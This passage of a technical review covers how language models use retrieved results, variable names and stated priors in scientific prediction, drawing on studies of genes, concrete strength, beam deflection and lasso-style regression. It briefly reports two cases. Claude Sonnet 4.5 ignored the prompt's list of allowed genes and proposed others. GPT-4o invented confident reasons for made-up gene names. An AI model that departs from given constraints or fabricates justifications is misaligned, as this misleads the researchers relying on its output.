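| Wainrib and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.8 | not run | 20.1 |
| Wainrib and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.3 | 18.4 | 20.4 |

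In the older study, no model did worse when the results were false. Picking genes at random gave 30.3 hits, so Qwen 2 was no better than chance, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well using only its pretrained knowledge. Two conventional search methods, which used the open models' embeddings of the genes, learned much better from the results. At least one of them beat the language model in nine of ten comparisons.

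Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, found 11 more hits with true results than with shuffled ones. It did slightly worse with shuffled results than with none, as expected if a model uses the results it is given. It typically found one hit and then tested genes for other proteins in the same group. The software helped by listing the most common opening letters of successful genes' names, which related genes often share.

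Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly benefited from the results, partly because it ignored the prompt's list of genes available for testing. Of the genes it proposed, 45.3% were real genes of the right kind but were not on the list. That share rose from zero in the first round to about 60% by the sixth, as the list ran short and the model relied on what it had learned in training. The software replaced these proposals with random genes.

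Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) confirmed the change in *Biology-in-the-loop* across several families of models on 20 other gene experiments. Hiding the outcomes lowered the score of every language model they tested. A much smaller network, which they had trained on 1,349 past experiments to learn from such results, improved considerably more when given the outcomes.

However, a model can use past results without benefiting from them. *Prior or Feedback?* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly adjusts neural networks for physics problems. Reassigning the past scores changed its next proposal, but rewriting the same scores in scientific notation did not, so the model was responding to the values. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) measures the benefit of consulting a language model repeatedly when a team can test only a few proteins. Repeated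 consultation scored 0.590 on ranking protein variants, against 0.600 for consulting the model once.

A shuffle test for concrete should replace the retrieved strengths with values drawn from the whole knowledge base, rather than swap them among similar mixes. In the earlier example of three mixes with strengths of 36, 40 and 44 MPa, swapping the first and last strengths moves the weighted average only from 39.3 to 40.7 MPa, so even a model that used the data perfectly would hardly change its forecast.

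### Impossible statistics in a source

A model can read a passage correctly, apply it to the right case and still be wrong because the source is unsound. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models detect unsound sources. Each prompt contained a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source disagreed with the others and backed its figure with a description of its method and some statistics. The model then gave its own estimate.

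In some versions, the statistics were impossible. For example, an analyst reported that 75% of 2,400 customers had stayed, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should be about 3.5 points wide, not 0.06.

The team measured how far the disagreeing source pulled the estimate:

pull = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (source's figure − average of the others).

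If the others average 82%, the source gives 49% and the model answers 55%, the pull is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.82. A pull of 0 means the model ignored the source, and 1 means it adopted the source's figure.

When given the claim by itself and told to review the statistics, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. They rarely caught a subtler error, a p-value too small for the method behind it. They also criticised every valid claim, so part of this success came from general fault-finding.

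Among four sources, the models gave impossible statistics almost as much weight as valid ones. Adding valid statistics to a description of the method increased a source's pull, and adding impossible ones produced about 74% of that increase. For Claude Opus 4.5, the pull was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in one case that the interval "seems unrealistically precise" but still gave the source significant weight. Technical jargon from the wrong field, however, gave a source no more weight than a bare claim. The models responded to whether the method sounded right for the subject but did not check its numbers.

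Pradhan and Goley then added warnings to the prompt. A general request to think critically had no effect. A checklist naming the exact errors made some models trust impossible statistics less, but it also lowered their trust in valid ones. They conclude that prompting only makes models more suspicious of all statistics. However, GPT-5.4 seems to have been more selective. With the checklist, the pull of impossible statistics on the model fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while the pull of valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. Such a checklist still works only if its author already knows which errors to expect.

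The test used business and public-health claims, and nobody has repeated it with engineering papers. A search for data on concrete could easily return a similar case, such as a reported strength of 41.30 ± 0.01 MPa from three samples. A program can compare that ±0.01 with the normal scatter of crushing tests before the passage reaches the prompt, which is safer than relying on the model to flag it.

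## Knowledge that variable names bring out without retrieval

Most tables have named columns, and the names can bring out a language model's pretrained knowledge without any search. In a table of beams, a column called "depth" can bring out the rule that deeper beams bend much less. A test of retrieval should measure what it adds to this knowledge, so a fair no-retrieval baseline keeps the correct names and units. If experimenters hide the names in the baseline, they may credit the retrieved passages with knowledge that the column names would have brought out.

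### How much names are worth

Ma and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They used 20 tables from nine fields, including structural engineering, chemistry, 3D printing, tooth measurements and urban transport. Each table has 113 to 821 rows and 4 to 30 input columns. Each prompt contained up to 100 randomly chosen rows with known answers and one row to predict. The model had to reply with a single number and no reasoning. The team repeated the experiment with five random selections of rows.

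The table shows the median R² over the 20 datasets. TabPFN, the strongest conventional model in most settings, got the same rows without names.

| Solved rows in the prompt | Language models, names hidden | Language models, correct names | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.4 | −0.335 | not possible |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.346 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.311 | 0.547 | 0.236 |
| 25 | 0.582 | 0.745 | 0.657 |
| 50 | 0.762 | 0.849 | 0.825 |
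| 100 | 0.825 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

With five rows, correct variable names raised the median R² by 0.343. With 100 rows, they raised it by only 0.04. Adding names helped about as much as doubling the number of rows, since 25 rows with names did nearly as well as 50 without.

Language models given variable names but no examples predict badly, partly because their forecasts are on the wrong scale. But even the best linear rescaling would have given a median R² of only 0.107. A model may correctly predict that more water weakens concrete, but not by how much in a particular laboratory's mixes.

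Memorised data probably do not explain these results. With five examples, the language models had lower errors than the conventional models on all six tables released after the language models were trained. Three of the six are weaker evidence, because they contain June 2026 records from bike-share and bus services that have published similar data for years. Eleven of the other 14 tables had never been public before.

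### Names must match their columns

A variable name could help by indicating a quantity's typical size or its effect on the outcome, or simply by revealing the field. Ma and colleagues separated these possibilities using prompts with five solved rows each. The table shows each gain relative to a prompt with the same numbers but no names.

| Names in the prompt | Gain in median R² |
|---|---|
| Correct names for inputs and output | 0.343 |
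| Correct names, but with every column multiplied by an undisclosed factor | 0.234 |
| Correct output name, with the input names attached to the wrong columns | 0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |
| Input names only | 0.334 |
| Output name only | 0.063 |

They call the match between a name and its values semantic grounding. Rescaling the values, which makes knowledge of typical amounts useless, removed about a third of the gain. Attaching the names to the wrong columns removed most of the rest, and what remained came almost entirely from the output name, which was still correct. Names from the right field therefore help little unless they are attached to the right values.

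If a model predicts better with correct variable names than with shuffled ones, the correct names may have helped, or the shuffled names may have done harm. In *Beyond Correctness*, Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in TabLLM, a language model tuned on table rows written as text. They added a third condition with placeholder names, which kept the format but carried no meaning.

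On a credit-risk table, ROC-AUC was 0.066 higher with correct variable names than with shuffled ones, but 0.003 lower than with placeholders, so the whole gap between correct and shuffled names came from wrong names lowering the score. On a table from a bank, shuffled names scored 0.032 higher than correct ones, although correct names scored 0.089 higher than placeholders. Sheem and colleagues then checked 18 published claims that such knowledge improves predictions, and only one had a control that clearly isolated the benefit.

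The main result of Ma and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares correct names with no names. Shuffled names did little harm, scoring slightly above no names. However, removing the names also changed the layout of the prompt from pairs such as "water: 175" to bare numbers. The team therefore tried a second format in which every column had a code such as x1, and a list defined each code either by its real name or as "input variable 1". In this format, real names raised median R² by 0.305, close to the original gain.

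The gain on a typical table was much smaller than 0.305, which is the difference between two medians that can come from different tables. Comparing the two prompts on each table gave a median gain of 0.089. Six tables gained more than 0.2 and seven gained less than 0.03. Variable names helped little where they carried little meaning, as with the computed molecular properties in the drug tables, or where the numbers alone already gave good predictions.

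Words in a table's cells also bring out knowledge. The second format used codes in place of entries such as "male" and "female". Restoring the words in the nine tables that contained them raised R² by a further 0.214. By contrast, CARTE, a much smaller neural network that also reads column names, gained at most 0.025 from the names. A model apparently needs a lot of pretrained knowledge for names to be useful.

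### Domain vocabulary in the reasoning

Ma and colleagues also analysed the full reasoning that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5 write before answering. They chose these two because the other three models return only summaries. They deleted every word that appeared in the prompt, then counted the remaining domain terms, such as "stiffness" for structures and "molars" for teeth.

| Names in the prompt | Domain terms per answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Domain terms per answer, Qwen3.5 |
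|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Output only | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Output and a quarter of the inputs | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Output and half of the inputs | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Output and three quarters of the inputs | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| All | 13.2 | 17.2 |

When the models were given all the variable names instead of none, R² rose by a median of 0.25 for DeepSeek and 0.17 for Qwen. Without names, the models wrote mostly about the format of the data, using words such as "feature" and "numerical".

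Part of the rise in domain vocabulary comes from how the team chose the words. For each field, they used the 20 words that most distinguished reasoning with variable names from reasoning without them. They picked these words from separate runs, but a list chosen this way will almost always show a higher count when names are present.

The words may not be the reason the predictions improve. Three results suggest that the variable names could produce both the vocabulary and the accuracy.

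- The gain of 0.343 came from prompts in which the models wrote no reasoning at all.
- Turning reasoning on improved R² in only 49 of 100 combinations of model and dataset, although it cost about seven times as much. With correct names, the predictions with and without reasoning had a median correlation of 0.93.
- Instructions to treat the names as meaningful raised the median R² by 0.014, and instructions to consider causes as well raised it by less than 0.001.

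The reasoning budget was modest, at 2,000 tokens, so much longer reasoning might still help.

A direct test would examine the model's reasoning when the variable names are shuffled. The prompt would still contain words such as "shear" and "steel", so the model would probably use just as much engineering vocabulary, even though shuffling removes most of the gain in accuracy. That is a guess, because Ma and colleagues collected reasoning only with correct, partial or no names. Until someone runs the test, fluent domain vocabulary shows only that the model has recognised the field, which it can do without matching the names to the right numbers.

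### The beam-deflection test

In real tables, the names and the examples describe the same relationship, so it is hard to tell which of them a forecast relies on. Ma and colleagues built 25 tasks from textbook formulas to separate the two. One concerns a beam that rests on supports at both ends and carries a load in the middle. The load makes the middle sag by

deflection = C / (width × depth³),

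where width and depth are the dimensions of the cross-section, and C combines the load, the span and the stiffness of the material. Doubling the width halves the deflection, while doubling the depth divides it by eight.

The prompt gave five examples, all with equal width and depth, but neither the formula nor C. If C is 160 million and all lengths are in millimetres, a 100 by 100 beam sags by 1.6 mm and a 200 by 200 beam sags by 0.1 mm. The examples show that larger beams bend less, but not whether width or depth matters more.

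The model then had to predict the deflection for unequal dimensions. For the values 100 and 200, the answer depends on the names:

- if the first value is the width and the second the depth, the deflection is 160,000,000 / (100 × 200³) = 0.2 mm;
- if the first value is the depth and the second the width, it is 160,000,000 / (200 × 100³) = 0.8 mm.

The team asked for forecasts with the names in one order, with the names exchanged, and with neutral labels such as "first geometric dimension". It summarised each pair of forecasts in a relation score:

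score = log(forecast for 100, 200 / forecast for 200, 100) / log(0.2 / 0.8).

The score uses the two logarithms to compare the forecast ratio with the ratio that the original names imply. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 mm give a score of 1, and swapping them gives −1. A model that treats the two dimensions alike, forecasting 0.4 mm both times, scores 0.

On the beam task, the median score was 0.95 with the original names, −0.82 with exchanged names and 0 with neutral labels. The pattern was the same across the 25 tasks, which also covered topics such as pipe flow, radioactive decay and colliding wagons. On every task, the median score was positive with the original names and negative with the exchanged ones. In individual comparisons, exchanging the names moved the score in the expected direction 92.1% of the time and reversed its sign 68.6% of the time.

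The variable names alone made the difference. Memorised data cannot explain it, because the team drew a new C for each version of the beam task. But these are standard formulas with two inputs, and a field's knowledge about a table with 30 columns is rarely so clear.

### Names as a prior and examples as evidence

Ma and colleagues interpret the results in terms of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. The variable names set a prior, an initial belief about how the inputs affect the output, and each example can strengthen or weaken it. This prior is hidden in the model's weights rather than written out as numbers, as it would be for a regression, so researchers have to estimate it from the forecasts.

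In one test, the models received examples that contradicted the variable names. In the beam task, for instance, deflection would fall with the cube of the "width". When all five examples contradicted the names, the median score over 12 tasks and all models was −0.24, compared with −0.86 for the same examples with neutral labels. The names had slowed the models' shift towards the new data.

The team expressed this as a prior weight:

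prior weight = (score with names − score without) / (1 − score without).

With five contradicting examples, the weight is (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86), or about 0.33. The weight is 0 if the names have no effect and 1 if the examples have no effect. The table gives each model's average weight over one to five contradicting examples.

| Model | Prior weight |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 |
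| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 |

The team then fitted a simple formula for Bayesian updating to tests with 20 examples in the prompt. If a model starts with certain odds that the names are right, and each contradicting example divides those odds by a constant factor L, then after k such examples

odds = starting odds / Lᵏ.

For Gemini, the estimated starting probability was 0.92, or odds of 11.5 to 1, and L was 1.52. Five contradicting examples reduce the odds to 11.5 / 1.52⁵, or about 1.4 to 1, and a sixth makes the names slightly less likely to be right than wrong.

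The formula was fitted to cases with at most five contradicting examples. In four models, it predicted the prior weights well for cases with 8 to 20 such examples, with correlations of 0.87 to nearly 1. This describes the models' behaviour but does not show that they carry out such a calculation internally.

The formula did not fit DeepSeek-V3.2. It assumes that forecasts move towards contradicting examples at the same speed with and without variable names, but DeepSeek's moved about 2.2 times as fast with names. The names also had little influence on its forecasts, and this weak prior hurt its accuracy. When the examples could not distinguish the two relationships, its error was 46%, compared with 17% for Gemini.

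A strong prior is a risk when the data are surprising. On a task about the strength of soil, the forecasts kept following what the variable names suggested even when all five examples contradicted it. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts still did so when all 20 examples contradicted it. New research often produces a few measurements that disagree with the textbook, and a model with a strong prior may treat them as noise. An engineer testing an unusual binder, for example, could run the same examples with and without names. If the two sets of forecasts differ widely, the names are outweighing the measurements, and a conventional model can provide a useful third forecast.

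### When examples displace a known formula

Examples in a prompt can reduce a model's use of pretrained knowledge even when they agree with it. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, tested GPT-5.2 on 60 tasks from five fields, each with an exact answer. Each task required the model to work out a hidden quantity and then apply a textbook formula. The model attempted the tasks both without examples and with ten examples generated by the same formula.

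| Field | Correct without examples | Correct with ten examples | Answers derived from the formula, without → with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | 100% → 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | 91.8% → 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | 99.8% → 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | 87.8% → 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | 85.7% → 65.7% |

In every field, the model used the formula less often when it had examples and more often fitted a pattern to them. In one economics task, the correct derivation gave 1,481.5. With examples, the model started the same derivation but estimated the last step by interpolating between two examples and got 1,544.8. In geoscience, the model without examples had often recalled the right formula but used the wrong convention for a parameter, and the examples corrected this. Three other models also got worse in economics and better in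 geoscience when given examples.

The change of method explains only part of the drop in economics. If the answers that still used the formula had stayed as accurate as before, the score would have fallen to about 81%, but it fell to 72.7%. The examples apparently also made the model less accurate when it used the formula.

Ma and colleagues interpret this as the prior losing weight as examples accumulate. That is consistent with the change of method but does not explain the loss of accuracy. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would treat examples generated by a formula as evidence for that formula, so they should not make its answers worse. Examples are most likely to help when the model has only rough knowledge, as with most measured data, and to hurt when it has already learned an exact formula.

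### Names removed from training explanations

The tests so far changed only the prompt. In *ReSS*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether domain knowledge matters in a model's training text. They fitted a decision tree to each of five medical and financial tables. For each case that the tree got right, GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation that followed the tree's steps. In one step for a diabetes patient, the glucose level was 179, above the tree's cut-off of 127.5, and the explanation added that this suggests the body is not clearing glucose effectively. The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on the explanations.

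| Accuracy | Decision tree | Language model trained on answers only | Language model trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 78.5% | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| Diabetes | 76.6% | 73.6% | 81.4% |
| Credit risk | 72.4% | 71.2% | 76.7% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 73.1% | 73.6% | 75.8% |
| Loan default | 77.5% | 77.6% | 78.7% |

In the ablation, Yi and colleagues replaced all names and categories with placeholders such as "Feature A" and told GPT-4.1 not to add domain knowledge. Models trained on these explanations were about as accurate as the decision tree on all five tables. They conclude that the extra accuracy came from the domain knowledge in the original explanations.

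Here, unlike in the prompts of Ma and colleagues, written domain content may have improved the predictions. The models trained only on answers also saw the real names but did about as well as the tree. However, the ablation removed the names, the categories and the domain comments together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. The gains are also uncertain on the smaller tables. The home-loan test sets had 62 cases each, so a gain of 4 points amounts to only two or three applicants, although the team averaged the results over three splits.

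A model's explanations can be false even when its predictions improve. Yi and colleagues checked the trained model's reasoning for invented features, misstated values and wrong comparisons, and found such errors in fewer than 2% of steps. They did not check whether its medical and financial claims were true. GPT-4.1 also had the correct answer when it wrote each training explanation, so it was justifying a known result.

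### Causal questions with meaningless names

A model can also rely on variable names when it should reason from the data. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) tested this with CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each question supplies the probabilities needed to answer it, so the names should not matter. In one, an alarm rings 42% of the time for people who do not drink coffee and 66% of the time for those who do, and the model must say whether drinking coffee makes the alarm more likely to ring. Yu and Zhou replaced the variable names with X1, X2 and so on.

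On questions about the effect of changing a variable, replacing the variable names lowered the accuracy of five small models from 61.8% to 54.2%, where guessing gives about 50%. Accuracy fell most on familiar subjects, by 21.3 points for vaccines and 12.1 for smoking. On a separate set of CLadder questions whose variables already had made-up names, replacing the names made no difference on average, but the models were close to guessing on these questions from the start, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Both results suggest that the models often answered from associations they had already learned about smoking or vaccines instead of working through the probabilities.

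However, the replacement itself caused some of the errors. In the coffee question, it replaced "drinking" with a placeholder, producing "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" In another printed example, the original question is about freckles, but the altered one is about the drug treatment. Yu and Zhou argue that bad grammar cannot be the main cause, because the losses are concentrated in particular types of question and subject.

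They found larger drops, of 27.0 and 11.1 points, on two other tests, but these drops are weaker evidence. Those tests measure everyday common sense, and the team replaced every noun. A question about what happens when X1 meets X2 may no longer have an answer, so even a model that reasons well would fail it.

Larger models also had this problem. Nine models with 70 billion or more parameters lost an average of 6.7 points on the CLadder questions. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, lost only 3.2, but about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer.

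## Domain knowledge as priors and penalties in a statistical model

An engineer can ask a language model to state its prior knowledge as explicit numbers rather than leave it implicit in forecasts. For the concrete table, the language model might rate how much each ingredient matters for strength, or estimate the effect of water and give an uncertainty for that estimate. A regression then starts from these numbers and adjusts them to fit the measured mixes. The better the original numbers match the measurements, the more the forecast relies on them.

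### Choosing variables by name alone

*LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024), an early version of the idea, had no such check against data. It asked language models to pick the useful variables from their names and a description of the task. In one version, the language model scored each variable from 0 to 1, for example rating the importance of blood pressure for predicting heart failure. In another, it ranked all the variables. In a third, it added variables one at a time and was told the accuracy of the resulting regression after each step. The team then fitted a regression using only the chosen variables.

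With GPT-4, all three versions did about as well as the lasso, a standard method that picks variables from the data. The main tests used 14 tables with roughly 10 to 70 variables. Four of the tables appeared after the models were trained. On one of these four, about YouTube, GPT-4's scores gave better predictions than any data-driven method. The scores also worked well on census data and hospital records with about 3,000 variables. The smallest model, Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, was close to random on another of the four newer tables. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may choose better.

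This method cannot recover from a mistake by the language model. If the model leaves out curing temperature, the regression cannot use it, however strongly the measurements depend on it. Two tables with identical headings can also follow different patterns, for example if one covers ordinary concrete and the other covers concrete with an unusual binder.

### Penalties set by a language model

Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, kept every variable and used the ratings to make some of them harder to include. The lasso is a linear regression that chooses the coefficients β to minimise

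½ Σ (measured − predicted)² + λ Σ wⱼ |βⱼ|.

The first sum measures how well the model fits the data, and the second penalizes every nonzero coefficient. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and the penalty factor wⱼ adjusts it for variable j. In the plain lasso, every wⱼ is 1.

If the inputs are standardised (rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and uncorrelated, the lasso shrinks each input's slope towards zero by λwⱼ/n, stopping at zero, where n is the number of rows and wⱼ is the input's penalty factor. A low penalty factor can therefore keep an input with a weak signal in the model. Suppose λ/n is 0.30 and an input has a slope of 0.25. With a penalty factor of 1, the coefficient is zero and the input drops out. With a factor of 0.5, the slope shrinks by only 0.15, so the input stays in the model with a coefficient of 0.10.

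In LLM-Lasso, the language model gives each variable a score vⱼ, and a low score means that the variable is important. The penalty factor is

wⱼ = vⱼ^η.

The exponent η sets how much the scores count. A variable with a score of 0.5 gets a factor of 0.5 when η is 1 and 0.25 when η is 2, while a variable with a score of 1 always gets a factor of 1. When η is 0, every factor is 1 and the method is the plain lasso.

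The software chooses η by five-fold cross-validation. It divides the training samples into five parts and, for each candidate η, fits the model on four parts and measures its error on the fifth, repeating this until each part has served once as the test. It keeps the η with the lowest total error. If the scores contain nothing useful, η should be at or near 0.

The team gave the scores a fairly small influence in its cancer experiments. The language model scored genes from 0.1 to 1, and the team added 2 to each score before applying the exponent η, giving a range of 2.1 to 3. With η at 1, the highest-scoring genes get a penalty only 30% below that of the lowest-scoring ones. With η at 4, the penalty is 76% lower. The team capped η at 1 for OpenAI's o1 and at 4 for GPT-4o.

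### Scores from a gene database

Two of the three cancer tasks used unpublished data, so the language models could not have memorised them. One was to distinguish follicular lymphoma, which usually grows slowly, from diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, which needs treatment at once. Its data covered 130 tumour samples and the activity levels of 1,592 genes, more than 12 times as many genes as samples. The other used 161 samples to distinguish diffuse large B-cell lymphoma from mantle cell lymphoma. The third task used public data on 1,017 samples and 1,000 genes to distinguish two types of lung cancer.

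The knowledge base was OMIM (Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man), a database of human genes and the diseases associated with them. Zhang and colleagues split its records into passages and indexed them by embeddings. When they first searched with the whole prompt, the results matched the description of the laboratory method instead of the genes, so they wrote a separate query for each gene about its relevance to the two cancers. For each batch of 30 or 40 genes, the system removed duplicates from the retrieved passages and put the rest into the prompt, and the language model scored the batch.

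The wording of the prompt also mattered. The team tried prompts that explained the penalty factors through Bayesian statistics, the program code or an adversarial game. A simpler prompt worked better than all three. It told the model to give low scores only to genes with established evidence, and to expect most scores to be close to 1.

Across ten random splits of the samples, LLM-Lasso with retrieval made fewer errors and used fewer genes than LLM-Lasso without it, the plain lasso and the other standard methods. Larger language models generally gave better scores, especially with retrieval, but retrieval made DeepSeek-R1's scores less useful. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the long retrieved context harmed some models while others could pick out the relevant parts, but they did not test this. The comparison had no control with unrelated gene records, so it does not show how much of the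 gain came from the content of the retrieved passages.

To illustrate what retrieval adds, the team asked GPT-4o about the gene BCL6 with and without OMIM. The answer without OMIM described the gene's general role in the immune system, while the answer with it gave the size of the protein and the region of the chromosome involved in some lymphomas. The second answer is more detailed, but an accurate description of a gene does not by itself produce a better penalty.

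Accurate predictions did not always come from biologically plausible genes. With GPT-4o's scores, the regression often kept BCL2, BCL6 and AICDA, which earlier research links to the change from follicular to aggressive lymphoma. The plain lasso did not keep them consistently. With o1's scores, many of the chosen genes had little connection to the literature on the disease, but the predictions were accurate, and Zhang and colleagues could not explain why.

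### Random strings in place of gene names

The team then tested the case where the language model has no knowledge of the genes. For the mantle cell lymphoma task, it took the 800 genes that OMIM marked as most relevant and replaced their names with random strings, after checking that no string was a real gene name. It did not change the measurements. GPT-4o received the full list and scored every entry.

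The language model wrote confident analyses of genes that do not exist. It gave the string Z8ED a penalty of 0.6 for a "possible weak connection to cellular proliferation processes", and it described PC6LOW as part of the regulation of cell division. The standard prompt probably encouraged this, because it required a score and a reason for every gene and prohibited disclaimers about missing data.

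LLM-Lasso's accuracy stayed comparable to that of the plain lasso. Jeong and colleagues' method, which selects variables directly from the scores, did noticeably worse than picking genes at random. A random choice draws on real and renamed genes alike, whereas scores based on invented reasons can systematically favour the wrong genes. LLM-Lasso could limit the effect of such scores because cross-validation compared them with measured outcomes.

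A reader could not have detected the problem from the reasons alone, because they had the same form as the reasons for real genes. The reader would have had to search for the gene name or test the reasons against data.

### The limits of the "never worse" guarantee

LLM-Lasso uses cross-validation to pick the η with the lowest error, and the candidates include η = 0, which is the plain lasso. The chosen model therefore cannot have a higher cross-validation error than the plain lasso. It can still do worse on new patients, because cross-validation error is only an estimate from the training samples. Zhang and colleagues' argument does not support their broader claim that LLM-Lasso can never perform worse than the plain lasso, whatever the quality of the scores.

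In an invented example, the plain lasso misclassifies 20 of 100 training samples in cross-validation and the model with η = 3 misclassifies 19. The rule picks η = 3, although a difference of one sample could easily be luck. The risk of a lucky choice grows with the number of candidates, because the lowest of many noisy error estimates is likely to be too low.

Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, showed the problem in simulations. They generated data with 1,000 variables, of which 20 had an effect, and either 100 or 250 rows. They also generated artificial importance ratings from 1 to 5, where an ideal rater would give 5 to the 20 variables with an effect and 1 to the rest. Their quality measure is 1 for perfect ratings and about 0.5 for random ones. At a quality of 0.7, the average rating is 1.2 points from the ideal.

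LLM-Lasso did much better than the plain lasso when the ratings were good, but at a rating quality of 0.7 or below, its coefficient error was up to 1.64 times the plain lasso's. With 100 rows and a quality of 0.7, it wrongly included 35.6% of the irrelevant variables rated 5 and never included a relevant variable rated 1. Skinner and colleagues suggest that cross-validation selects ratings of middling quality because they improve the fit enough, even though they point to many wrong variables.

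The simulation allowed η to go up to 10, so with ratings from 1 to 5, one variable's penalty could be almost ten million times another's (5¹⁰). Zhang and colleagues used the same range of η in their preliminary simulations, but the largest penalty ratio in the cancer experiments was about 4. The failure is real, but it probably overstates the danger of LLM-Lasso when the ratio is kept that small.

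### Ratings as probabilities of inclusion

Skinner and colleagues propose a different way to use the ratings, which they call the LLM Sparsity Prior. It builds on the spike-and-slab model, a Bayesian regression in which each variable is either out, with a coefficient of exactly zero, or in, with a coefficient drawn from a wide distribution. Before looking at the data, the method gives variable j the probability

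θⱼ = s × wⱼ^η / (average of all w^η)

of being in. Here w is the rating, so a high number now means important, and s is the overall share of variables that the analyst expects to matter. If s is 0.02, the average rating is 2 and η is 1, a variable with a rating of 5 starts at 0.05 and one with a rating of 1 starts at 0.01. If η is 0, both start at 0.02.

The method learns η along with the coefficients instead of choosing it by cross-validation. It starts with a 50% probability that η is exactly 0, in which case the ratings have no effect, and spreads the rest over ten positive values. Ratings that disagree with the data shift the probability back towards η = 0. In the simulations, random ratings left the results almost the same as without ratings, and good ones cut the coefficient error to about a quarter.

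The team then predicted the rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, 60 hours after heart surgery. It used unpublished records of five groups of 163 to 265 patients, with more than 1,000 variables in each group. GPT-5.2 rated the variables from their descriptions, without retrieval. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 100, for the ordinary spike-and-slab model and a newer variant, the spike-and-slab lasso.

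| Patients | Spike-and-slab | With ratings | Spike-and-slab lasso | With ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80 years old | 4.34 | 4.11 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Female smokers | 8.00 | 7.31 | 7.17 | 7.04 |
| Black men | 6.83 | 6.29 | 6.31 | 6.29 |
| Liver disease | 3.66 | 3.63 | 3.49 | 3.61 |
| Weakened immune system | 17.57 | 17.17 | 14.30 | 13.71 |

The ratings lowered the ordinary model's error in all five groups, by 5% on average, although the gain was smaller than the standard error in the last two. The stronger variant gained less from the ratings and got worse with them for patients with liver disease. Even without ratings, it beat the ordinary model with ratings in four of the five groups, so choosing a better statistical method helped more here than adding the language model's knowledge.

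When the team put GPT-5.2's estimates of each variable's probability of mattering directly into the ordinary model, the error rose in every group. For female smokers, it rose from 8.00 to 10.61. Sorting variables into five grades is easier for a language model than estimating probabilities, and it lets the statistical model estimate the overall share of useful variables from the data.

The ratings helped more when data were scarce. In the group over 80, the gain for the spike-and-slab lasso was 0.16 with 100 training patients and 0.02 with the full training set. The kidney study did not include LLM-Lasso, so the two methods are compared only in the simulations.

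### When a numerical prior helps

Penalties and inclusion probabilities use only a variable's importance, while a Gaussian prior also specifies the direction and size of its effect. For standardised inputs, the language model might give water a coefficient of −0.3, meaning that one standard deviation more water lowers strength by 0.3 standard deviations. It also gives a variance t², with a smaller value indicating more confidence in the coefficient.

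If the input is uncorrelated with the others, the regression combines the guess m with the slope z from the data:

estimate = (m / t² + n × z / s²) / (1 / t² + n / s²).

Here n is the number of rows, and s² is the variance of the noise, the part of strength that the inputs do not explain. Suppose m is −0.3, t² is 0.1 and s² is 1. If ten mixes give a slope of −0.6, the guess and the data count equally, and the estimate is −0.45. If 90 mixes give the same slope, the data count nine times as much as the guess, and the estimate is −0.57.

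A prior has a benefit and a cost. It steadies the estimate, because a few noisy rows can no longer move it far, but it also pulls the estimate towards a guess that may be wrong. Let d be the difference between the guess and the true coefficient. Zou and Liu show that the prior lowers the expected squared error, compared with using the data alone, if

n × (d² − 2t²) ≤ s².

With s² = 1 and t² = 0.1, a guess that is wrong by 0.6 gives d² − 2t² = 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16. The prior then helps when n is at most 1/0.16 = 6.25, so for up to 6 rows. A guess that is wrong by 0.4 gives 0.16 − 0.20, which is negative, so the prior helps for any number of rows. The table shows the expected squared error of the coefficient.

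| Rows | Data alone | Prior wrong by 0.4 | Prior wrong by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.093 | 0.182 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.080 | 0.149 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.062 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0096 | 0.0112 |

With 100 rows, the three errors are almost the same, so neither a good prior nor a bad one has much effect. That is probably why the priors in Riegler and colleagues' test barely changed the forecasts for the full concrete table.

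Overconfidence makes a wrong guess more harmful. A prior that is wrong by 0.6 would help at every sample size if its variance were at least 0.18, because twice the variance would then be at least the squared error, 0.36. If a model gives the same guess a variance of 0.01, the prior helps only with up to two rows of data.

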